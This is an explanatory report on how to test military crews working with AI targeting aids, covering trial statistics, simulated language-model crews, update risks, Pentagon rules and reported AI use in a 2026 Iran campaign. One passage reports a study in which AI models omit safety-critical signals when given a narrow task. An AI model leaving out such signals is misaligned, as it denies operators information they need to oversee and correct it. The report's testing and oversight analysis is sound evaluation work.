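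The bound also depends on the confidence level the programme chooses. US Navy testers commonly accept 80 percent, according to the Operational Test and Evaluation Force's *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020). At that level, 20 clean crews give a bound of 7.7 percent, and a bound of 1 percent takes only 161 exposures. These figures are lower only because the programme accepts a larger risk of being wrong. The handbook advises analysts to weigh the consequences of an error before they choose, and few errors are more serious than a strike on friendly forces.

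A bound of 13.9 percent is less alarming when the event is rare. If friendly trucks get such labels once in 500 sorties, the bound implies at most about one attack in 3,600 sorties.

Testers can also calculate the chance that a trial will reveal a failure at least once. If the failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent exposures, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs in 10 percent of exposures, the chance reaches 90 percent when *n* is ln 0.10 / ln 0.90 ≈ 21.9, so testers need 22 exposures.

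| Share of exposures in which crews fail | Chance that 20 crews show at least one failure | Exposures needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 10% | 88% | 22 |
| 5% | 64% | 45 |
| 1% | 18% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,302 |

Trials of ordinary size can therefore find common team-level failures but cannot rule out rare ones. Small trials are still worth running because some failures are very common once the event occurs. Pilots in the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled missed 32 percent of unexpected events. With a failure that frequent, a trial of six crews, each facing one event, would have a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

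*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), a paper on nuclear control rooms, estimates that it may take up to 1,000 observations to see a rare error with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Even a trial with 1,000 observations would have a 37 percent chance of missing the error.

### Why 60 observations can be worth 24

Crews are hard to get. The National Academies note that budgets and schedules keep operational tests small. In 2022 the US Navy could not spare enough of its fleet for a timely evaluation of its submarine sonar, according to *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Testers are therefore tempted to give each crew more events.

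But events faced by the same crew are not independent. Some crews check every label and others hardly any, so after a crew's first few events, the next one adds less information. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of events per crew and *ρ* is the within-crew correlation. The correlation is 0 if a crew's result on one event says nothing about its next, and 1 if each crew always gets the same result.

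With 10 crews, six events each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 60 observations are equivalent to 60 / 2.5 = 24 independent ones. If none of the 60 showed a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 11.7 percent instead of 4.9.

More events per crew would not help much. With 20 events each, the 10 crews would give 200 observations, equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and no number of events could raise that above 10 / 0.3, or about 33. Thirty crews with two events each would also give 60 observations, but these would be equivalent to about 46 independent ones.

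Testers seldom know the correlation in advance, and 10 crews are too few to estimate it well. At 0.1, the 60 observations would be equivalent to 40 independent ones, and at 0.6 to only 15, so a cautious plan should still work if the correlation is at the high end of its plausible range. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019) recommends models that account for such groups in the data. *The Effect of Extremes in Small Sample Size on Simple Mixed Models* (Pinelis, Carter and Wojton, 2018) warns that the sample sizes these models require can be prohibitive.

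The events are a sample too. If every crew meets the same truck in the same valley, even a trial with 100 crews reveals little about how crews would handle other trucks. Testers can prepare several versions of the event and divide them among the crews without adding runs.

### Getting more from few crews

For a decade, the US Navy tested its submarine sonar by having two submarines hunt each other at sea. It upgraded the software many times, but the tests never showed a statistically significant improvement. The Navy never tested two versions in the same event, and the target and water conditions differed each time.

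The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) then proposed a larger laboratory test, described in its *Test and Evaluation*. Fleet operators at a mock-up of the console watched recordings of real encounters, processed by either the old or the new software, and declared when they detected the submarine. In 120 runs, the new version cut the median detection time by about 46 percent. The laboratory could play recordings from only one sonar array at a time, whereas a crew at sea has to watch all the arrays.

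**Comparing each crew with itself.** Replaying a recording removes differences between targets. Testers can remove much of the difference between people by having each crew work both with and without the aid. If a crew's two scores have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* crews give as precise a comparison as two separate groups of *n* / (1 − *ρ*) crews each. At a correlation of 0.3, 20 crews tested both ways give the same precision as about 57 crews split into two groups. Correlation therefore makes the comparison easier, although it makes a failure rate harder to estimate. This holds only if the first run does not change how the crew behaves in the second, so the method suits routine tasks better than surprises, which lose much of their effect after the first exposure.

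Testers need fewer runs if they vary several conditions at once. Suppose they want to measure the effects of the aid, heavy workload and darkness, with 16 runs on each side of every comparison. Changing one condition at a time from a common baseline takes 64 runs. A factorial design takes only 32, because testers run each of the eight combinations four times and every run counts in all three comparisons. With many conditions, even a factorial design needs too many runs, so testers leave out some combinations and assume that those have no special effect.

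That assumption is risky here because team-level failures often arise from combinations of factors. An aid might help by day and do harm at night. Measuring the difference between those two effects as precisely as the aid's average effect takes four times as many runs. In DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), the head of the office complained that government and industry were sizing tests by calculations about the overall average. A trial sized that way could easily miss the harm at night.

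**Timing crews instead of passing or failing them.** Pass-or-fail measures can need five to ten times the resources of continuous ones, such as response time, according to the Navy handbook. Suppose crews have 10 seconds to notice a change, and all 20 crews pass with each of two displays. The pass rates are identical, but the median time is four seconds with one display and six with the other. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 1 percent of crews would be late with the first display and 10 percent with the second.

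The prediction depends on the shape of the curve beyond the slowest crew that testers saw. The sonar analysts also found that a lognormal curve fitted their data, and they assumed that operators who missed a submarine would have found it with more time. That assumption is reasonable for operators who are searching, but a crew that wrongly believes it is still under orders to hold fire isn't looking for anything and might never notice its mistake.

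In *sequential testing*, testers check the evidence after each crew and stop once it is strong enough to accept or reject the system. Suppose a failure rate of 5 percent is acceptable, 25 percent is not, and testers tolerate a 10 percent risk of rejecting a good system and the same risk of accepting a bad one. A trial of fixed size would need 20 crews. In a sequential trial, testers start with a ratio of 1 and multiply it by 5 (0.25 / 0.05) for each failure and by 0.79 (0.75 / 0.95) for each success. They reject the system if the ratio rises above 9 and accept it if the ratio falls below 1/9. They can therefore accept it after 10 crews without a failure, or reject it if two of the first six fail. They must set the stopping rule before the trial, because anyone who watches the results and stops when they look good will accept too many bad systems. The software must also stay the same throughout,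 and later crews must not have heard about the event from earlier ones.

**Adding data from earlier tests.** Suppose 2 of 40 crews failed in a simulator during development, and 3 of 10 failed in the operational trial. Pooling the results gives a failure rate of 10 percent, which hides the 30 percent rate in the operational trial. IDA describes Bayesian hierarchical models, which combine several phases of testing while allowing their failure rates to differ. The more the rates differ, the less the early results count. But two or three phases provide little evidence of how much phases usually differ, so the analysts' prior assumptions matter. Developers also keep changing AI systems, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons why results from particular tests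 may not generalise.

**Choosing cases by simulation.** Testers who use automated searches in simulation to find a system's errors can also use the results to choose cases for their limited runs with crews. The simulation has to rank the cases roughly correctly, but it does not have to predict exact failure rates. Testers can check the ranking by including a few cases that the simulation rates as easy. According to the National Academies' *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation*, the test of the US Army's Stryker armoured vehicle made little use of simulation or developmental test results to allocate runs, so planners could not add runs where earlier tests had found problems.

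### Simulated crews

If a programme can't get enough people for a trial, it could simulate them too. The armed forces have long used simple models of operators' workload, and researchers are now trying large language models as stand-ins for people.

Supporters of simulated crews hope to cover far more situations. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, argue that the usual methods of estimating human error assign probabilities to individuals doing predefined tasks, so they cannot represent how a team silences doubts or settles on a wrong diagnosis. The members of a simulated crew talk to one another, and a programme could run such crews overnight through thousands of combinations of fault, workload and handoff.

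Some evidence suggests that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI models. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) gave the same visual searches to 1,250 people and to AI models that can interpret images. The models made more errors on the searches that took people longer, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Testers might use a model to sort images by difficulty before any analyst sees them.

Models also often err in the same direction as people, but by a different amount. In a forecasting task described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the ideal forecaster would not have reacted to new fluctuations. People reacted with a strength of 0.59 and GPT-4 with 0.16. A trial that used GPT-4 in place of people would have shown the bias but badly underestimated its size.

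The most relevant evidence for automation bias is less encouraging. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared language models with people from an earlier experiment, who saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers covered five subjects and varied in how certain they sounded. When the AI sounded unsure about college mathematics, people relied on it 15 percent of the time, while one small model relied on it 83 percent of the time and another never did.

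In a second version of the test with larger models, the best model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also misjudged the differences between subjects by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points.

These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the best current models are far more capable. It isn't clear that a more capable model is a better stand-in for a tired operator. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of specific people and found that newer models did not reliably reduce the number of real participants needed. The simulations could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people would differ from the average.

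Simulated crews can add information to a small sample of real crews only if they predict individual crews' results. If *r* is the correlation between real crews' results and the predictions for them, *n* real crews plus unlimited simulated ones give at most as much information as *n* / (1 − *r*²) real crews. For 20 real crews, that limit is about 22 crews at a correlation of 0.3 and 39 at 0.7.

Critics doubt that models fail for the same reasons as people. An operator may miss a change because she has watched a quiet screen for two hours, or because the last 500 labels were correct. Testers could tell a model that it is tired, but *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which simulated 12 real studies of where people first click on a screen, found that assigned personas had only superficial effects. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns a lapse that models do have,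 in which they omit safety-critical signals when given a narrow task but would otherwise report them. This resembles an operator's omission error, but a display that prevents it in a model might not help a person.

Simulated people can also mislead testers about which part of a team is failing. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that AI agents gave missing or incorrect outputs in 31 percent of cases with simulated users and in 12 to 24 percent of cases with real users, depending on the group. It concludes that simulation may exaggerate the agent's own errors and hide the difficulties that arise with real people, which a team-level trial is meant to find.

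The control-room study shows that it is hard to get a model to make a human mistake. Xiao and colleagues had models play the crews in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In the runs that met all their criteria, the simulated Three Mile Island crew took an average of 135 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident.

But a hidden moderator program monitored the conversation and privately corrected any character that departed from history, for example by recovering too soon. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that without the moderator, the characters would have revised their diagnosis faster than the real crew did. A test of a new weapon could not use such a moderator, because there would be no history to enforce. The instructions for each character also described how it responded to authority, and the models' training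 data probably included accounts of both accidents. The simulated crews suppressed dissent completely in all 42 valid runs, which would be surprising in real crews.

A programme can still use simulated crews to prepare a trial. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve an experiment's design before real ones take part. Testers could use simulated crews in the same way to look for confusing instructions or gaps in an event's script. If a simulated crew attacks the recovery truck because two messages arrived in the wrong order, testers can stage that sequence for real crews.

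Testers need to compare the simulated failure rates with real ones before relying on them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this for every new application, after finding that small changes in wording made models' answers differ from people's. Testers could have simulated crews face events that real crews have already faced, without giving the model the real crews' results, and compare the failure rates for each event.

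Reports should also state who the operators were. The Department of Defense uses "virtual simulation" for real people operating simulated systems, but Cooley and Oswalt (2024), in *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, propose a definition in which the operators may be software. Under that definition, a programme could report 299 failure-free virtual runs in which no person took part, and the 1 percent bound would apply only to the simulated crews.

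## From trial results to a fielding decision

Suppose that in a trial with real crews, Kite 2 labels a friendly recovery truck as a missile launcher, and 9 of the 20 crews approve the attack. The official who decides whether to field Kite 2 has five options, each requiring different evidence: order a redesign, restrict how crews use it, change procedures or training, accept the risk in writing, or refuse to field it.

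| Response | Example for Kite 2 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Remove the confidence figure when Kite 2 sees a vehicle only from above | A retest with new crews |
| Restrict use | Allow attack requests only after a look from the side | A software test if Kite 2 enforces the limit, or a retest with crews if they have to remember it |
| Change procedure or training | Crews ask headquarters about friendly vehicles before every attack | A retest with crews who trained some weeks earlier |
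| Accept the risk | A named commander signs for the expected number of attacks on friendly vehicles | No retest, but an estimate of the harm and a date when the acceptance ends |
| Refuse | Crews keep their present equipment | No retest, but figures on how crews perform with that equipment |

The retest of a redesign needs new crews because the original ones now know about the truck. It should also repeat the comparison run with a real launcher. Suppose only 3 of 20 new crews attack the truck once the confidence figure is gone, but the number that attack the launcher falls from 17 to 8. The crews have become more reluctant to attack anything, and no better at telling the two vehicles apart. Twenty crews are also too few to show that the failure rate is low, since with three failures the 95 percent upper bound is still about 34 percent.

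A restriction is most dependable when software enforces it. If people have to apply it, they must remember it and recognise the situation it covers. In 1994, the F-15 pilots' rule on radio settings did not cover the Black Hawk. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Kite 2 takes about 40 seconds to arrange a look from the side, so the retest should count the launchers that fire during that delay.

New training is often the cheapest response, and instructors will naturally teach crews about the event that went wrong. A crew that has learned to be suspicious of recovery trucks may still accept a wrong label on a fuel tanker, so the retest should use a different version of the event. The retest should also be as busy as a real mission, because crews may skip a procedure when they are under pressure. The pilot in the Nogales drone crash did not use a checklist that would have kept the engine running.

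A commander who accepts the risk should sign for a number. If the wrong label appears once in 500 sorties and 45 percent of crews then attack, a force that flies 2,000 sorties a year should expect

2,000 × (1/500) × 0.45 = 1.8 attacks on friendly vehicles a year.

The upper bound for 9 failures in 20 is about 65 percent, which raises the figure to 2.6. Few commanders would treat "about two attacks a year on our own vehicles" the same way as "moderate risk". The document should also name the software version and conditions it covers, so that a later commander does not inherit a risk that nobody has reconsidered.

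Refusing to field the system carries risks too. If crews using their current equipment attack friendly trucks in 8 of 20 similar runs and miss more launchers, keeping that equipment may be the worse choice.

### Why a model update can void the evidence

An update that makes fewer mistakes can still worsen the team's results if those mistakes are harder to catch, as with algorithms A and B. The same can happen if the new mistakes are no harder to catch but occur where crews have stopped looking.

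Suppose Kite 2's software labels 1,000 vehicles. Crews have learned that it does badly on images taken from directly above, so they check those labels carefully and miss only 25 percent of the wrong ones. They trust the other labels and miss 80 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from directly above | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong labels from other angles | 20 | 50 |
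| Software's accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Wrong labels from above that crews miss | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong labels from other angles that crews miss | 16 | 40 |
| All wrong labels that crews miss | 36 | 45 |

The software has improved, yet a quarter more wrong labels get past the crews because they are still checking the kinds of images it used to mislabel. The crews would probably adjust in time, but for some of them it would take a mistaken attack.

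Engineers can look for this before they release an update by running both versions on the same images and counting the *new mistakes*, which are images the old version labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the update corrects 75 old mistakes and makes 45 new ones, the total falls from 100 to 70, so overall accuracy improves despite the 45 new mistakes. The programme could decide beforehand how many new mistakes, and of what kinds, would require crews to return to the simulator.

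Some updates need a retest even if every label stays the same. Crews may respond differently if the new version reports higher confidence, produces more cues or returns control sooner. If an update only speeds up the software's start-up on the ground, the earlier trial results probably still apply.

### What official rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. As issued in December 2024, it requires each programme's test plan to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must check whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits.

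The plan must also include measures of the model, such as accuracy, precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real targets that it finds. The earlier aid that gave 49 false cues for every 19 correct ones had an accuracy and a recall of 95 percent, but a precision of 28 percent. Reporting all three would alert testers to the false cues, but would not show how crews respond to them. The manual lets each programme decide how many crews to test and set the team's pass mark.

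For updates, the manual requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger further testing after fielding, and testers to record how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. Test organisations must also support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear. This is a sensible safeguard, but a crew that doesn't know which version is running could apply the wrong habits, as in mode confusion.

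The largest gap is that the manual's teaming requirements exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning. They therefore do not cover a language model that ranks targets, although other test rules may still apply.

Weapons also come under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets guidelines for reducing the likelihood and consequences of failures. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply this definition mainly to drones and munitions, and that it should explicitly cover software that chooses targets and directs weapons.

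In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so readers of recent test reports should check which version the testers followed.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebooks give advice on how to carry out such tests. The guidebook on autonomous systems lists task-based certification as one method, which could suit a system that has passed on some tasks and failed on others. But the department considers its teaming measures immature, so a programme could have the teaming strategy the manual calls for and still run a weak trial.

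Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It builds on the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. This principle is harder to test than the American requirement on unexpected behaviour, because testers can see whether a crew reacts but have to infer what it understands, for example from prediction probes.

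### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing a GAO review, reports that the test office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173.

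That review, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in unfamiliar fields. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the armed services might use a fast-track acquisition route to avoid some tests. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. When a system is updated, testers need the old results to compare the new version's mistakes with the previous one's.

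The remaining staff had an interest in describing their workload as too heavy, and the list of programmes was shorter for several reasons, so these findings do not show that any particular weapon was poorly tested. Congress had also asked the office for its own account of how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

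Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive parts of Manual 5000.101, which is department policy, although the manual also cites laws on operational testing.

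The strategy also sets a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If testers ran two crews a day, a trial with 20 crews would take ten working days, plus time to prepare the events and analyse the results. Most of the models that vendors release this often are generative, the kind that the manual excludes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the department raised the number of vendors approved to supply such models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Testers may learn little about a crew's work with one vendor's model from a trial with another's.

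The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. In most weapons, that ability depends partly on the operators, so testers cannot establish it by testing the software alone.

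The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of models. Kane and Chaudhry criticise it for requiring new models within a month, but that target comes from the January strategy. They also criticise it for not making any office responsible for assurance, though it assigns the job of submitting standard test methods to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. Their complaint about money is stronger, since the memorandum provides no funding for this work.

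The Pentagon's responsible-AI division was understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises a GAO report of 14 October. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the department had not completed 29 of 64 planned efforts by April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken up the division's time.

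GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that the department address the staffing problem and define the council's duties and how often it should meet. The department had told GAO of 378 uses of AI by February. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in three of the ten cases GAO selected for its survey, respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. Ten selected cases can't represent all 378 uses, but if nobody monitors a system's outputs after fielding, an update can change its mistakes without anyone noticing.

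### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

By then, US forces had used AI to help choose targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

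The strike total is an official figure, while the account of Claude's role comes from the press. Neither shows how many strikes relied on AI-suggested targets, how many suggestions people rejected, or how often the suggestions were wrong.

The pace is hard to interpret without staffing figures. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If five teams shared the work around the clock, each would have had about seven minutes per target; with fifty teams, each would have had about 72 minutes. Seven minutes might be enough to confirm a well-known airfield but not to establish who is inside a building.

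Critics argue that operators' role in such decisions needs more scrutiny. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to defer too readily, and that the department has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match its use of AI. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

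Experiments on automation bias make these concerns plausible, but they don't show that operators in this campaign approved targets without checking them. Press coverage has also connected the debate to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The figures above don't establish whether AI played any part in choosing that target. To find out how carefully operators checked targets, investigators would need records of how long they spent on each one, what evidence they opened before approving it, which suggestions they rejected and which errors came to light later.

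### The case for speed and the case for waiting

The January strategy argues for speed on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." If a system would protect troops, every month without it leaves them exposed. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E shot down over Iran on 2 April 2026. Rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. An uncrewed aircraft would have avoided the danger of that rescue.

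Advocates also argue that forces learn faster by using a system than by discussing it. Their main example is Ukraine, whose battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew one application at a time as soldiers needed new functions. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement. But its recommendation is close to what supporters of joint trials want. It says American forces should do their early learning in training and exercises, where they control the conditions, and evaluate how the systems behave and where they fail.

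Combat is a poor source of data on an operator's mistakes, although it provides real fear, real fatigue and an enemy who adapts, which no trial can. Suppose crews accept 900 of 1,000 suggested targets. Later evidence may show that some of the 900 were wrong, but crews will seldom learn how many of the 100 they rejected were real targets, or which targets the software missed. There are also no crews working without the software to compare them with.

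The strategy calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. A crew that approved every suggestion would score well on usage and speed, and commanders might not discover its mistakes until much later.

A decision-maker can put both sides' costs into one comparison. Waiting for a trial saves lives overall if

P(serious flaw) × P(trial finds it) × lives the flaw would cost > months of delay × lives the system would save each month.

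Suppose the system would save two lives a month and the trial takes three months, so waiting would lose six lives. Officials think there is a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw that makes crews fail in one exposure out of ten. A trial with 20 crews has an 88 percent chance of revealing such a flaw. If the flaw would lead to 20 deaths before anyone corrected it, the trial would save about 5.3 lives on average, and immediate fielding is slightly better. If it would lead to 40, the trial would save about 10.6 and is worth the wait. These inputs would be rough guesses, but writing them down would show whether two officials disagree about the flaw or about the benefit.

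The department can also limit what it loses by waiting. It could use Kite 2 to search for targets while testers examine its attack requests, as long as the software prevents crews from using the untested function. It could also start the trials earlier. In December 2025, GAO argued that the Pentagon's test organisations could help deliver weapons faster if they were proactive instead of reacting late in development. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the removal of many administrative barriers is overdue, but they add that hurried evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators may learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out where it fails.

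### Questions to ask of a test report

A reader without access to the raw data can still learn a good deal by putting these questions to a test report:

1. **Does the pass mark measure the result of the mission task?** The algorithm's accuracy and the operators' trust in it are not substitutes.
2. **How did the operators do without the machine, and the machine without the operators?** The cases should have been equally difficult.
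3. **Who operated the system?** Look for the kind of people who will use it in service, and be wary if developers, hand-picked veterans or simulated users took their place.
4. **What went wrong during the trial, and did the crews expect it?** Look for wrong outputs, lost links and unrequested mode changes.
5. **Did the trial include friendly vehicles that crews could have attacked by mistake?**
6. **How common were targets, compared with the field?**
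7. **What happened on the hardest cases?**
8. **How many separate crews took part, and how high could the failure rate still be?**
9. **Did the testers ask crews what the automation was doing and who had control?**
10. **Which dangers from the hazard analysis did nobody test?** The report should list them and give reasons.
11. **When did the programme set its pass mark and difficulty levels?** Both should predate the results.
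12. **Is the version that crews tested the one that the force will use?** If not, look for a comparison of the two versions' mistakes.
13. **Which fixes did new crews confirm?** A promise of better training is not evidence that it works.
14. **Who accepted the remaining risk, and until when?** The report should give a name, an estimate of the harm and an expiry date.
15. **Who ran the trial, and who else can examine the data?** An independent team should be able to check the conclusions.
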